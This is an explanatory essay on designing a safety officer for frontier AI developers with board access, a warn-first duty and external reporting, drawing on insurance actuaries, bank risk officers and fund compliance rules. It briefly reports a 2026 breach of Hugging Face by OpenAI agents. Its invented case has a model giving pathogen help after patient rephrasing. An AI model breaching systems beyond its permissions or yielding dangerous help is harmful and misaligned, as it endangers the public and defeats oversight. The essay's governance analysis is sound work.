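# Internal escalation duties for AI safety staff: board access and reporting to regulators

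## What an escalation duty is, and the gap it is meant to close

An escalation duty is a legal or contractual obligation to report a concern to more senior people in an organisation and, if necessary, to a public authority. The fullest example in financial law is the appointed actuary, whom an insurer must appoint by law to value its liabilities and report on its condition. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could have a similar office. Its holder, the safety officer, would have guaranteed access to the board of directors and would have to warn management first of any danger they found, then report to a public authority if management did not act. No published proposal seems to combine these three elements for AI developers, so the design described here is a reconstruction, modelled on the insurance role with parts taken from banking, auditing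 and existing AI proposals.

### Who sees a danger and who decides

In most large companies, different people govern and manage. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (Bank for International Settlements, 2023) sets out this division for banks, and it is much the same in other companies. The board of directors approves the strategy, oversees how management carries it out, and has ultimate responsibility for key appointments and risk management. Senior management, meaning the chief executive and the other top executives, runs the business within that strategy. A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject, such as audit, risk or pay, on behalf of the whole board. Senior management should keep the board informed of all material matters, including breaches of risk limits and concerns that staff have raised through whistleblowing procedures.

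That last expectation matters a good deal because non-executive directors work part-time and have few other sources of information. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the result as a principal-agent problem: the board answers for the risks, while the executives who take them control most of what the board knows. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell directors what they think directors want to hear. His example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Some of them then had to resign after an outcry. Many details were not public when Schuett wrote, and he doubts that anyone can say what a better reporting line would have changed, but the episode shows how much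 can depend on what a board knows.

At a frontier developer, the researchers and engineers who test a model are usually the first to see a danger, but they do not decide whether training continues or when the model is released. Often they belong to the group that built the model, which gives them reasons to interpret a worrying result favorably. Schuett adds that several developers have promised in writing to pause if their safeguards fall short, and that a pause would cost so much that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. A result passes from a tester to a research lead, then to an executive and then to the board, so several people with an interest in the release date can shorten the report before the board sees it.

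Regulators are even further removed from what safety staff see. CNA reported in September 2026 that companies in the United States may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose alarming behaviour found in testing unless it involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents, including the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, from outside researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Outsiders are even more likely to miss a danger that has appeared only in testing.

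### The three duties in one invented case

Suppose a frontier developer plans to release a model in three weeks. A tester finds that, after patient rephrasing of the questions, the model gives an untrained user practical help with making a dangerous pathogen. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, calls for stronger safeguards before a model with this capability is released. The research lead thinks the test is unrealistic and wants to keep the release date. The tester takes the result to the safety officer.

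The officer now has a warn-first duty, which means she must tell management about a problem and give it a chance to act before reporting it externally. She writes to the chief executive, sets out the result and the rule in the framework, and asks for a decision within a week. If management holds back the release and repairs the safeguards, the matter ends without any authority hearing of it. In this case, the chief executive replies that the release will go ahead.

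She then uses her board access, the right to put information before the directors without management's consent, including in private session. The chief executive cannot keep the item off the agenda or insist on attending. Board access is a standing right, so she could have gone to the directors earlier, and the company has a duty to hear her. Her own escalation duty comes from the rule that she must go to the directors when a serious warning goes unanswered.

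The directors hear the officer and the research lead, and they side with management. The officer must now make an external report, which is a report to a public authority, under her own name and with the test result and management's answer attached. Lawyers would call the conditions that bring this duty into force its trigger. Here the trigger has two parts, a serious danger and a warning that led to no action, and both are open to dispute. The research lead denies the danger, and the chief executive could argue that she acted on the warning by considering and rejecting it.

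The safety officer cannot stop the release at any point. The decision stays with management and the board unless the authority has the power to intervene and uses it.

### A right to speak and a duty to speak

Debates about cases like this one tend to run together four arrangements that bind different people.

Whistleblower protection is law that forbids retaliation against a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger. An employee whom the company punishes can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the job back. The law permits disclosure but does not require it, so the tester in the invented case would break no rule by saying nothing. If the tester did speak up, the law may well not apply. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a very similar example, in which a company releases a model despite tests showing that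 it can help someone make bioweapons. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of a violation of law, so it would not protect an employee who told the government about a release that broke no law. California has since added protection for warnings about catastrophic AI risks, but only above a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

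The duty to file an incident report, by contrast, falls on the company. Under California's SB 53, for example, the developer must report critical safety incidents to a state office, according to an overview of frontier AI regulations by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If the company's managers and lawyers conclude that nothing reportable has happened, an employee who disagrees has no report to file. In the invented case, the managers and lawyers might be right, since there is only a test result so far.

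Some advisers have a right to be heard by the board. Under the principles that BIS summarises, for example, a bank's chief risk officer, the executive who heads its risk function separately from the units that take the risks, should have access to the board. Access prevents the adviser from being shut out, but it does not oblige the adviser to raise a concern, and the directors may hear the concern and do nothing.

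A personal duty to escalate binds a named safety officer, whatever the company has decided about its own reporting. Recent policy proposals contain related measures but treat them separately. In November 2026 a panel of experts advised California to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees and, as a separate item, to shorten the deadline for companies' critical incident reports, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also treats mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection as two gaps in the law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed that developers name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for complying with their safety framework, and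 that they describe their whistleblowing procedures. This proposal comes closer to the safety officer's role than the other two do, but responsibility for compliance is different from an obligation to tell an authority that the company is not complying, or that it complies and the model is dangerous anyway.

The preference for rights over duties goes back at least to June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024) argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements made it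 even harder to speak out. OpenAI had asked departing staff to choose between their vested shares and a promise never to criticise the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage.

The signatories asked developers for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk; to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed. These commitments would allow people to speak without obliging them to. The signatories also accepted something close to a warn-first rule, under which concerns should go through the anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists, although that channel bypasses management. They did not believe that "bespoke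 structures of corporate governance" would be enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. That objection applies to a safety officer who is paid by the company and can report only to its board. External reporting partly addresses it, provided there is an authority able to understand the reports.

An escalation duty matters even for an officer who already has permission to speak. According to research that Schuett cites, insiders keep quiet because loyalty conflicts with their own values and because they fear retaliation. If speaking is optional, an officer does nothing wrong by staying silent, and her colleagues will feel that she has chosen to turn on them if she reports. Under a duty, staying silent is a breach for which she can be held personally accountable, and reporting is an ordinary part of the job that everybody knew about when the company appointed her. She can truthfully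 tell the chief executive that she has no choice.

A duty may also make retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. A dated warning that the officer had to write, followed by a dated reply, would not settle such a dispute, but it would give a court more evidence.

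These arguments are about how people are likely to behave, and nobody has yet tried the duty at an AI developer. The duty also needs legal support. Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official, but LawAI notes that this applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The pathogen result may not involve a violation. The statute or contract that creates the duty would therefore also have to release the officer from confidentiality, or she would breach her confidentiality obligation by reporting the result.

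### Where the office sits in a company

Large companies, especially financial firms, commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is the standard account. The first line is the units that deliver the product and take the risks that come with it. The second line, which includes risk, compliance and security teams, helps those units manage the risks and also monitors and challenges them. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which has no management role, is accountable to the board, and judges whether the other two lines' arrangements work. The IIA replaced the paper in July 2026 with a new statement that addresses boards first, but the core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

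*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the first line at an AI developer as running from research leads and product managers up to the executives in charge of research and products. In the invented case, the research lead is in the first line, and the tester is in the second if she works in a separate safety team. Internal audit would assess whether the directors can trust how the company tests models and decides what to do about the results. It would not normally handle the pathogen result itself.

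The safety officer's work places her in the second line, where roles are "never fully independent from management", according to the IIA paper, whatever their reporting lines. The paper calls for the board to hold private sessions with the head of internal audit, but treats a direct line to the board for a chief risk officer as something a company may want or a regulator may require. The safety officer would need access to the board like that of the head of internal audit, even though her work is more like a chief risk officer's and keeps her close enough to the models to know what a test result means.

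The officer would also depend on colleagues for information. Schuett reports a criticism from the finance literature that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An escalation duty could make this worse, because a research lead who knows that the officer must report a serious danger has a reason to keep early results from her. She would therefore need a right of access to people and test data, such as internal auditors have.

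In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the three lines model. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. He warns that even good evidence from other industries might not apply to AI companies, because they put unusual weight on research and the risks from a general-purpose technology are broader than those of most products.

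The same doubt applies to the escalation duties that the safety officer would inherit from finance. Those rules developed to deal with insolvency, and they rely on people trained to measure it. An actuary can compare an insurer's solvency ratio, its available capital divided by the capital the rules require, with a figure in the rulebook. The actuary may have to argue about the assumptions behind the ratio, but both sides know what it is supposed to measure. The safety officer has a test result whose meaning the research lead disputes. The harm in question has not happened, and it would fall mostly on people with no connection to the company. It is unclear whether an office designed for financial risk can work for this kind of risk, and which of its parts would have to change.

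## The insurance actuary: one office with all three duties

In Canada, an insurer's appointed actuary meets with the directors every year and has a duty to warn management in writing and to inform the supervisor if the company does not respond properly. Germany and Australia have similar offices with different rules on who is told what. Britain also had such an office, and its best-known failure developed while one man was both the actuary and the chief executive.

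### Why an insurer can fail while it looks rich

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future payments using statistics, such as how long people live, and assumptions about what investments will earn. Insurers depend on these estimates because customers pay premiums years before they make claims.

Suppose a life insurer sells 10,000 policies for $1,000 each and promises to pay $2,500 on every policy in twenty years. If its investments earn 5% a year, each $1,000 grows to about $2,650, which covers the promise and leaves a profit. If they earn 3%, it grows to only about $1,810. At that rate the insurer needed about $13.8 million on the day it sold the policies, but it took in only $10 million. It has promised more than it can pay, but it has $10 million in the bank and no claims due for twenty years. In the meantime it can pay dividends, and it can sell more of the same policies, which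 increases both its bank balance and the eventual shortfall.

Managers who prefer the 5% figure may honestly believe in it. But it also makes the insurer's liabilities look smaller and its profits larger, and few directors or policyholders could tell if it were wrong. The law therefore gives the valuation to a named expert. That expert is likely to be among the first to realise that the company cannot keep its promises, so it makes sense to give the same office a duty to warn.

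### Canada, step by step

Sections 357 to 370 of the Government of Canada's *Insurance Companies Act* (1991) set out most of the rules for the office. The board appoints the actuary, and the company must immediately notify the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, who heads the federal supervisor, OSFI. The chief executive and the chief operating officer can hold the post only with the Superintendent's written permission, which lasts at most six months. The chief financial officer also needs permission, and the audit committee must first tell the Superintendent in writing that it expects the actuarial work to be independent.

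The directors can dismiss the actuary, and these sections do not require them to give a reason or get the Superintendent's consent. But an actuary who resigns or loses the post must send the directors and the Superintendent a written statement of the circumstances and reasons. No successor may accept the post before asking for that statement and either receiving it or waiting fifteen days without a reply. An appointment that skips this step is void. If a board dismisses an actuary over an unwelcome valuation, the Superintendent and the next actuary are therefore likely to learn of it.

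The actuary can require current and former directors, officers and employees to give access to the company's records and explain them, as far as they reasonably can. Staff who do so in good faith are not liable in a civil action for what they tell the actuary. A safety officer would need the same power, though it would help her only if she had some idea of what to ask for.

Board access is the weakest part of the Canadian office. The actuary must meet the directors at least once each financial year to report on the company's financial position, but the directors can send their audit committee instead. The company's external auditor can attend and speak at every meeting of the audit committee, and can also call one. The Act's division on actuaries gives the actuary no such rights and does not provide for a session without management.

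Section 369 sets out the warning procedure. Suppose the actuary of the invented insurer concludes that its investments will earn about 3%, and that the company must raise capital or stop selling the policy. The actuary must report this in writing to the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and send the directors a copy at once. If the actuary then thinks that the company is not taking suitable action, the actuary must immediately send the same report to the Superintendent, and must also tell the directors that it was sent.

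Each step depends on the actuary's opinion, including whether the problem is material and whether the company's response is good enough. A chief executive who considers a warning and rejects it could hardly claim to have acted on it, because a refusal counts as suitable action only if the actuary thinks it does. But the section sets no deadline for management, so the actuary also decides how long to wait. Depending on temperament, an actuary could go to the Superintendent within days or wait for months while management commissions another study, and it would be hard to prove that either choice broke the law.

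The directors get their copy of the warning while management still has a chance to respond, so a chief executive cannot keep it from the board. The Act does not require a board decision before the Superintendent is told. The safety officer in the pathogen case had to wait for the directors to side with management, but a Canadian actuary could report to the Superintendent as soon as it was clear that no suitable action was being taken, provided the directors knew about the report.

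Section 370 gives the actuary's statements under the Act qualified privilege, which generally means that nobody can win a defamation claim over them without proving malice. An actuary who acts in good faith is also not liable for damages over a warning or an exit statement, but neither protection guarantees the actuary's job.

The Superintendent also hears from the actuary in ordinary years. OSFI's guideline *Appointed Actuary* (2023) calls for an annual report on the company's expected future financial condition, which the company files within thirty days of presenting it to the board. An emergency report would therefore reach people who already know the company's figures and how its actuary usually presents them.

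The procedure remains in force, according to the text the Government of Canada published in June 2026. It is harder to establish how often actuaries have used the last step, and even a count would be difficult to interpret. Few reports to the Superintendent could mean that the threat of one prompts managers to act, or that actuaries are avoiding conflict.

### Germany: a named person in place of product approval

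Germany created its responsible actuary in 1994 (Schaumlöffel, 2018, *The role of actuaries in the German supervisory system*). BaFin's *Circular 3/1995 (VA)* (1995), which the insurance supervisor of the time sent to companies, explains that the actuary had a special responsibility, including protecting the interests of the insured, because insurers no longer needed official approval for their tariffs and the calculations behind them. The state replaced its advance checks with a named person inside each company who was answerable for the calculations. A government that does not want to license AI models one by one could do something similar.

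Before appointing an actuary, a company had to send the supervisor a signed CV naming every firm the candidate had worked for, a certificate of good conduct, and a declaration about criminal proceedings and insolvencies. The CV also had to disclose any close personal relationship with a member of the company's boards. The circular asked companies to minimize conflicts of interest and extended the rules on managers' pay to the actuary.

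German insurers have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which oversees it. Under section 141 of the Insurance Supervision Act, the supervisory board appoints and may dismiss the responsible actuary, according to *Actuaries in Life Insurance*, a summary by the German actuarial association (DAV). So the executives whose figures the actuary certifies cannot remove the actuary on their own.

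In Germany, the actuary must certify each year that the company has correctly calculated its premium reserve, the money set aside for future claims. An actuary who sees that they might have to refuse or qualify the certificate must inform the management board and BaFin, the current supervisor. This can involve the supervisor earlier than in Canada, where the actuary must first have concluded that the company is not doing enough.

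DAV's summary names both recipients but does not specify whether management gets a chance to correct the problem before the actuary reports to BaFin. Gesetze Bayern's *VersoG*, a Bavarian law on public pension institutions, is more explicit about the order. An actuary who realises that the institution cannot meet its obligations in the long run must inform both of its boards without delay. A further step follows if the boards do not take sufficient measures.

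A developer could copy the actuary's signature requirement by having its safety officer certify, before each major release, that the company had followed its safety framework. An officer who could not sign would have to explain why, and management would usually know about the problem beforehand. But the certificate could be accurate even if the model were dangerous in a way the framework does not cover.

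Private health insurance in Germany has a second guardian with considerably more power, an independent actuarial trustee who must agree before an insurer can raise premiums. The rule exists because the policies last for life and replace the public system for about a tenth of the population. Although the trustee is not an employee of the insurer, Schaumlöffel reported that courts were questioning how independent the trustees were, and that some past premium increases could be void if the courts found them insufficiently independent. A safety officer with a veto over releases might face the same problem, since opponents of a release could challenge it by questioning whether she had been independent enough to approve it.

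Schaumlöffel, who worked for BaFin, also said that lawmakers and supervisors were "quite content" with how the responsible actuary and the trustee functioned. This was a supervisor's opinion, given in a conference talk without supporting figures. However, a duty to give an opinion evidently does not ensure that the opinion will be blunt. In the same talk, Schaumlöffel said that the actuarial function, a related role that EU law requires in every insurer, should be "more outspoken" in its reports on underwriting, at least about long-term guarantees.

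### Australia: routine reports and a separate duty to raise the alarm

Australia's rules focus more on the actuary's standing inside the company. *CPS 320 Actuarial and Related Matters* (2026), a binding standard from the prudential regulator APRA, states that the office exists to give the board and senior management "unfettered access" to expert and impartial advice. The insurer must give the actuary access to the board, its committees, senior management and the auditors. The board must also approve a written framework that identifies which decisions need actuarial advice and when the directors themselves must consider it.

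Every year the actuary writes a Financial Condition Report on matters such as pricing, investments and capital, and must recommend remedies where the outlook is bad. The board gets the report in time to use it when preparing the annual regulatory accounts, and the insurer must send it to APRA within three months of the end of the period. The report must also include any concerns the actuary has about how the advice framework is working. If management has been taking questions to someone else to avoid the actuary, the regulator can learn about it from this routine document without anyone having to report it separately.

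Raising the alarm is a separate duty. The Life Insurance Act 1995 requires the appointed actuary to report certain matters to the company, including its directors or officers, or to APRA, depending on the matter. Sections 98 to 99 contain the details and the legal protections, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Professional Standard 202 Actuarial Valuations for Life Insurance Companies* (2020), which calls these obligations "whistleblowing", although the reports are compulsory. The standard adds that actuaries may need legal advice to understand which obligations apply to them, so the duty is probably hard to follow under pressure. The Institute's more recent *Professional Standard 103 Actuarial Review* (2024) repeats that appointed actuaries must report certain matters to APRA.

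Adding duties to the office can make it harder to fill. In 2016 the Australian regulator, APRA, said the actuary's role had become too focused on compliance, which made it hard to recruit and keep people, according to Money Management's *APRA moves on life/risk actuarial scrutiny* (2016). APRA reconsidered the role and issued CPS 320 in 2018. A safety officer's post would carry a similar risk. The researchers best able to judge a test result have other well-paid options, and many would turn down a job that consisted mainly of paperwork and personal liability.

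### British pension schemes and trivial reports

Britain also gave a reporting duty to the actuaries of workplace pension schemes. Parliament passed the Pensions Act 1995 after the publisher Robert Maxwell took money from his companies' pension funds. The Act required a scheme's actuary and auditor to write to the regulator immediately if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken a legal duty in running the scheme, and that the breach was likely to be of "material significance" to the regulator's work. They did not have to warn the trustees first and wait for a response.

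The usual account is that cautious advisers then sent in many reports about minor administrative breaches. This is plausible, since an adviser risked a penalty for staying silent and lost little by reporting too much. But the account remains anecdotal without a reliable count of the reports and of how many proved useful.

The Pensions Act 2004 kept the material significance test and extended the duty to others, including trustees and employers. The more useful change was probably the new regulator's accompanying code on which breaches it wanted reported, with examples sorted into red, amber and green. If the usual account is right, a word such as "material" in a statute does little to prevent trivial reports until the regulator gives examples of what it means. Canada's procedure also filters out minor problems, because a company can correct them after the actuary's letter without the Superintendent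 needing to see them.

### Equitable Life: when the actuary is the chief executive

Equitable Life was a British mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. For decades it sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for converting savings into a yearly income. As interest rates fell and people lived longer, the guarantees became very expensive, and the society had not set aside enough to pay for them. It tried to limit the cost by giving smaller final bonuses to policyholders who used their guarantee. In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it could not do this. The society closed to new business later that year and afterwards cut the value of its policies.

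Roy Ranson was the society's appointed actuary for much of the time the problem was growing, and for several years he was also its chief executive. While he held both posts, a rule like Canada's section 369 would have required him to write a warning to himself and then decide whether his own response was suitable. Lord Penrose, who led the official inquiry and reported in 2004, placed most of the blame on the society's own management. The non-executive directors had relied on actuarial advice from the chief executive that they were poorly equipped to challenge.

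Combining the two posts was only one of the causes. The regulators received the society's valuations for years and did not question them hard enough. A separate actuary might have made the same assumptions, especially if the chief executive had trained or promoted that person. But a separate actuary could at least have disagreed with him, and the directors would then have known that the assumptions were open to dispute.

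The British regulator later abolished the appointed actuary in life insurance. It split the work between an actuary who advises on the valuation and another who looks after the interests of policyholders who share in the profits. The board became formally responsible for the valuation, and the auditors had to take independent actuarial advice on it. Canada deals with the same danger by restricting who can hold the office. Under its rules, Ranson could have held both posts for at most six months, and only with the supervisor's written permission.

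For an AI developer, the equivalent rule would exclude the chief executive, the head of research and anyone else whose bonus depends on a release from the office. A small company may find this awkward, because the people who understand its models best are often in charge of building them. Canada's six-month exception is reasonable for a sudden vacancy, but it would not help a company that had nobody else to appoint.

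### A profession behind the office and a supervisor who can read the report

An actuary who confronts a chief executive has support from outside the company. A Canadian appointed actuary must be a Fellow of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries and follow its rules of conduct. OSFI also expects at least three years of Canadian experience in the previous six, including a year of valuing insurance liabilities, and normally no adverse finding by the profession's disciplinary tribunal. In Australia, breaking the Actuaries Institute's valuation standard may count as misconduct. According to DAV's *Review of the financial position by the Responsible Actuary*, the German profession has a standard for reviewing an insurer's finances, backed by a disciplinary process.

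These arrangements help an actuary resist pressure from a manager. When the chief executive says that 5% is a good assumption, the actuary can point to a published standard that every competitor's actuary must also follow. Giving in could end the actuary's career, not just their current job. The manager knows this, and also knows that any replacement would be an actuary bound by the same rules.

OSFI also expects an independent actuary to review each part of the appointed actuary's work at least once every three years, and to look at material changes every year. The reviewer reports the findings to the board's audit committee and to OSFI, which intends to meet the reviewer from time to time. OSFI can therefore see whether an appointed actuary is unusually optimistic, and the appointed actuary has an experienced colleague to consult before sending a warning that might be wrong.

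Schaumlöffel notes that German law requires the office holder to have actuarial expertise and personal fitness, but not to belong to an actuarial association. The 1995 circular accepted a mathematics degree with actuarial training, plus at least three years of relevant practice. The supervisor then judged the individual, and it can still demand a replacement. In private health insurance, the actuary is usually an employee of the insurer, and the supervisor must confirm the appointment after checking the person's expertise (DAV 2025).

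Supervisors also need people who can understand what the actuary sends. Canada's Superintendent can appoint another actuary to redo a company's valuation and make the company pay for it. APRA can demand the actuary's working papers, which the insurer must take reasonable steps to keep for seven years. These powers let a supervisor test a warning instead of choosing between the actuary's word and the chief executive's. Regulators also have to use their powers, as the Equitable Life case shows.

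AI safety has capable people but lacks most of the other items on this list. No examination qualifies someone as a safety officer, and no professional body can discipline one who keeps quiet about a dangerous result. Developers' safety frameworks are written standards of a kind, but each developer writes its own, so an officer can only cite a document that her employer can change. Outside evaluators such as METR do something like peer review, but no general rule requires developers to use them or an authority to see their findings. In California, a state office receives companies' incident reports, but a safety officer's report would need to reach someone who could repeat the test, or order someone else to, before the model was released.

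Insurance law could rely on an existing profession. AI legislators would have to start from something closer to the German approach, in which the authority vets each candidate's training and experience and can insist on a replacement. That would keep out plainly unsuitable people, but it would be less help to an officer in a dispute with her chief executive, because she would have no shared professional standard to cite and the authority might have nobody able to judge who was right.

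## How banks guarantee a risk officer access to the board

A Canadian actuary meets the directors once a year and has no statutory right to see them without management present. Bank and fund regulators go further. Under their rules, board access has five parts: a reporting line to the directors, a right to attend their meetings, private sessions without executives, protection of the officer's pay and budget, and removal only with the board's consent. A gap in one part can make the others ineffective, because a chief executive who cannot stop a risk officer from writing to the board may still be able to keep her out of its meetings, cut her staff or dismiss her.

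### Three rules compared

Article 76(5) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive governs the risk management function of banks. The Federal Reserve's equivalent, section 252.33 in Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), covers the chief risk officers of bank holding companies, the companies that own banks. It is part of the rules for groups with at least $100 billion in assets, though risk officers at some smaller groups have the same duties under the Code.

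The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote Rule 38a-1 for investment funds. The rule, reproduced by FindLaw, concerns the chief compliance officer, who checks that the fund obeys securities law. A bank's risk officer must also judge dangers that break no law, so her work is closer to an AI safety officer's. However, the fund rule protects the compliance officer better than the risk officer is protected.

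| Part of board access | EU banks | Large US bank groups | US investment funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Direct to the supervising directors "where necessary" | To both the board's risk committee and the chief executive | Direct to the board |
| Right to attend | Direct access "where necessary" | No provision | No general right; a written report every year |
| Private session | Reporting independent of senior management, but no fixed session | No provision | At least once a year with the independent directors |
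| Pay and budget | Directors oversee pay; the function must have sufficient resources | Pay must be consistent with objective risk assessment | Board approves pay |
| Removal | Supervising directors must approve first | No provision | Only with the approval of the board and a majority of its independent directors |

The EU column describes the rules before their latest revision. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) required member states to apply the revision from 11 January 2026. According to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), the revision adds suitability requirements for "key function holders", a group that includes heads of risk, and extends the penalty regime to them.

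### Getting the warning into the room

Under the EU article, the risk function must be able to report independently of senior management to the directors who oversee the bank (in Germany, the supervisory board). It must also be able to raise concerns with those directors and warn them, as the European Banking Authority notes, but the article does not require it to do so.

The American bank rule is stricter on this point. It makes the chief risk officer responsible for reporting emerging risks and deficiencies in risk management to the board's risk committee. But it also makes the officer responsible for resolving those deficiencies promptly, which gives the officer a reason to describe them as nearly fixed. A frontier developer could avoid this by having engineering teams repair safeguards and the safety officer judge whether the repairs worked.

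Timing is also a problem. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the risk committee to receive and review the officer's reports at least quarterly. That suits a loan portfolio, which changes over months. In the invented pathogen case, the release was three weeks away, so a quarterly review could easily have come too late.

None of the three rules gives the officer a seat at every board meeting or lets her call one. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations comes closer. It covers futures commission merchants, the brokers who handle customers' trades in futures contracts, and requires the board or the "senior officer" to meet the chief compliance officer at least once a year and whenever the compliance officer asks. But the firm can send only the senior officer, who may be the person the complaint is about. A safety officer would need the right to meet the directors themselves within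 a few days of asking.

The case for private sessions comes from a 2003 scandal. American authorities found that some fund managers had let favoured investors trade rapidly in and out of funds at other investors' expense. The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the release that introduced Rule 38a-1, reported that executives had overruled their own compliance staff for business reasons. Those staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, or may have felt unable to approach them after management had overruled them.

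The SEC required the compliance officer to meet the independent directors every year with nobody else present, so that they could speak freely, including about whether management was cooperating. If she had to request each private session, everyone who heard of one would assume she was accusing somebody. Because the meeting is already scheduled, she can raise a half-formed worry without first deciding whether it justifies a confrontation.

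An independent officer can also miss information she needs. A fund usually has no staff of its own and hires an investment adviser to run it. After considering objections, the SEC decided that the fund's compliance officer could work for that adviser. It argued that an outsider would depend on what the adviser's senior managers chose to tell her, whereas an employee could hear things directly from the trading desk. It added that managers would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The same reasoning favours a safety officer who works inside the developer, provided that the company cannot use her employment against her.

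### Pay, budget and dismissal

Article 92 of the EU directive (consolidated text, European Union, 2024) requires a bank to pay its control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the businesses they check. The remuneration committee, or the supervising directors if there is none, must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. At a US fund, the board must approve the compliance officer's pay and any change to it, which prevents management from punishing her with a smaller bonus.

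Shares would make it harder to keep a safety officer's pay independent at an AI developer. An officer paid like her colleagues may hold stock that gains value when the company releases a successful model. She would then lose money by delaying a release, even if her salary were independent of the product teams. A careful rule would have to cover her shares too, for example by paying her in cash or by making her stock vest on dates that no release can affect.

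The budget gets much less attention. EU banks must give the risk function sufficient resources, but Article 76(5) does not require the directors to approve the function's budget or let the officer appeal to them against a cut. An AI safety officer's budget would include computing power and engineers' time. Without enough of either, she could be unable to test whether her concerns were correct, even if the developer respected all her rights to speak.

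Regulators have copied the removal clauses most often. Under Rule 38a-1, a fund's board can remove its compliance officer at any time and can stop the adviser from doing so. The rule also forbids anyone at the fund or its adviser to coerce, manipulate or mislead the officer in her work. The American bank rule's paragraph on the risk officer's position contains neither protection.

These clauses protect an officer from executives, but they do little for her if the directors agree with the executives, as they did in the pathogen case. The SEC said that the board can dismiss the compliance officer at will. It expected the threat of dismissal to keep her alert, because an officer who hid a serious failure would lose her job and another board would be unlikely to hire her. An officer who reports too much may face the same threat. The clauses also don't help if management makes the job so unpleasant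 that she resigns.

Telling a regulator about the departure helps with both problems. According to FindLaw, companies that keep records of swaps, a type of derivative, need board approval to remove their chief compliance officer and must then notify their regulator. Canada's rule for actuaries is better because it also covers resignations and requires the departing actuary to give reasons.

### The same clauses for online platforms

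The EU has already applied this model to technology companies. Its Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each of them to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has sufficient authority, stature and resources. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and may warn it about systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or to children. The head cannot be removed without the management body's prior approval. Prighter's *Investigate, Enforcement and Monitoring powers* shows the same removal clause in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers".

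Article 41 is evidently based on the banking article, since whole phrases are the same, but it gives weaker protection. A bank's risk officer can report, independently of senior management, to the management body "in its supervisory function", which also decides on the officer's removal. A platform's head of compliance reports to the management body as a whole, which may include the executives whose decisions she is questioning. Many American platforms also serve Europe through an Irish subsidiary. If the subsidiary is the legal provider, the guaranteed access may be to its board, while the real decisions are made in California.

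Another phrase carried over from banking fits platforms badly. A bank's risk officer warns about developments that may affect the bank. Under Article 41 the head of compliance may likewise warn where systemic risks "affect or may affect the provider", although such risks mostly affect users and the public. A platform would struggle to argue that a risk to an election could not affect it through fines or lost reputation. Still, a law for AI developers should state explicitly that the officer can go to the board about harm to outsiders, whether or not it would also hurt the company.

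The platform must give regulators the name and contact details of its head of compliance, and its compliance officers must cooperate with those regulators. Article 41 gives the head of compliance access to the management body but does not require them to contact the regulator when the management body ignores a warning.

### The designated person ashore

Shipping offers a precedent for a frontier developer's most serious risks, which involve physical harm. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. Captains in the company's fleet had earlier asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. Sekine (2022) explains in *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* that the disaster was a major reason for the International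 Safety Management (ISM) Code because it exposed the responsibility of the company's management as well as the crew's negligence.

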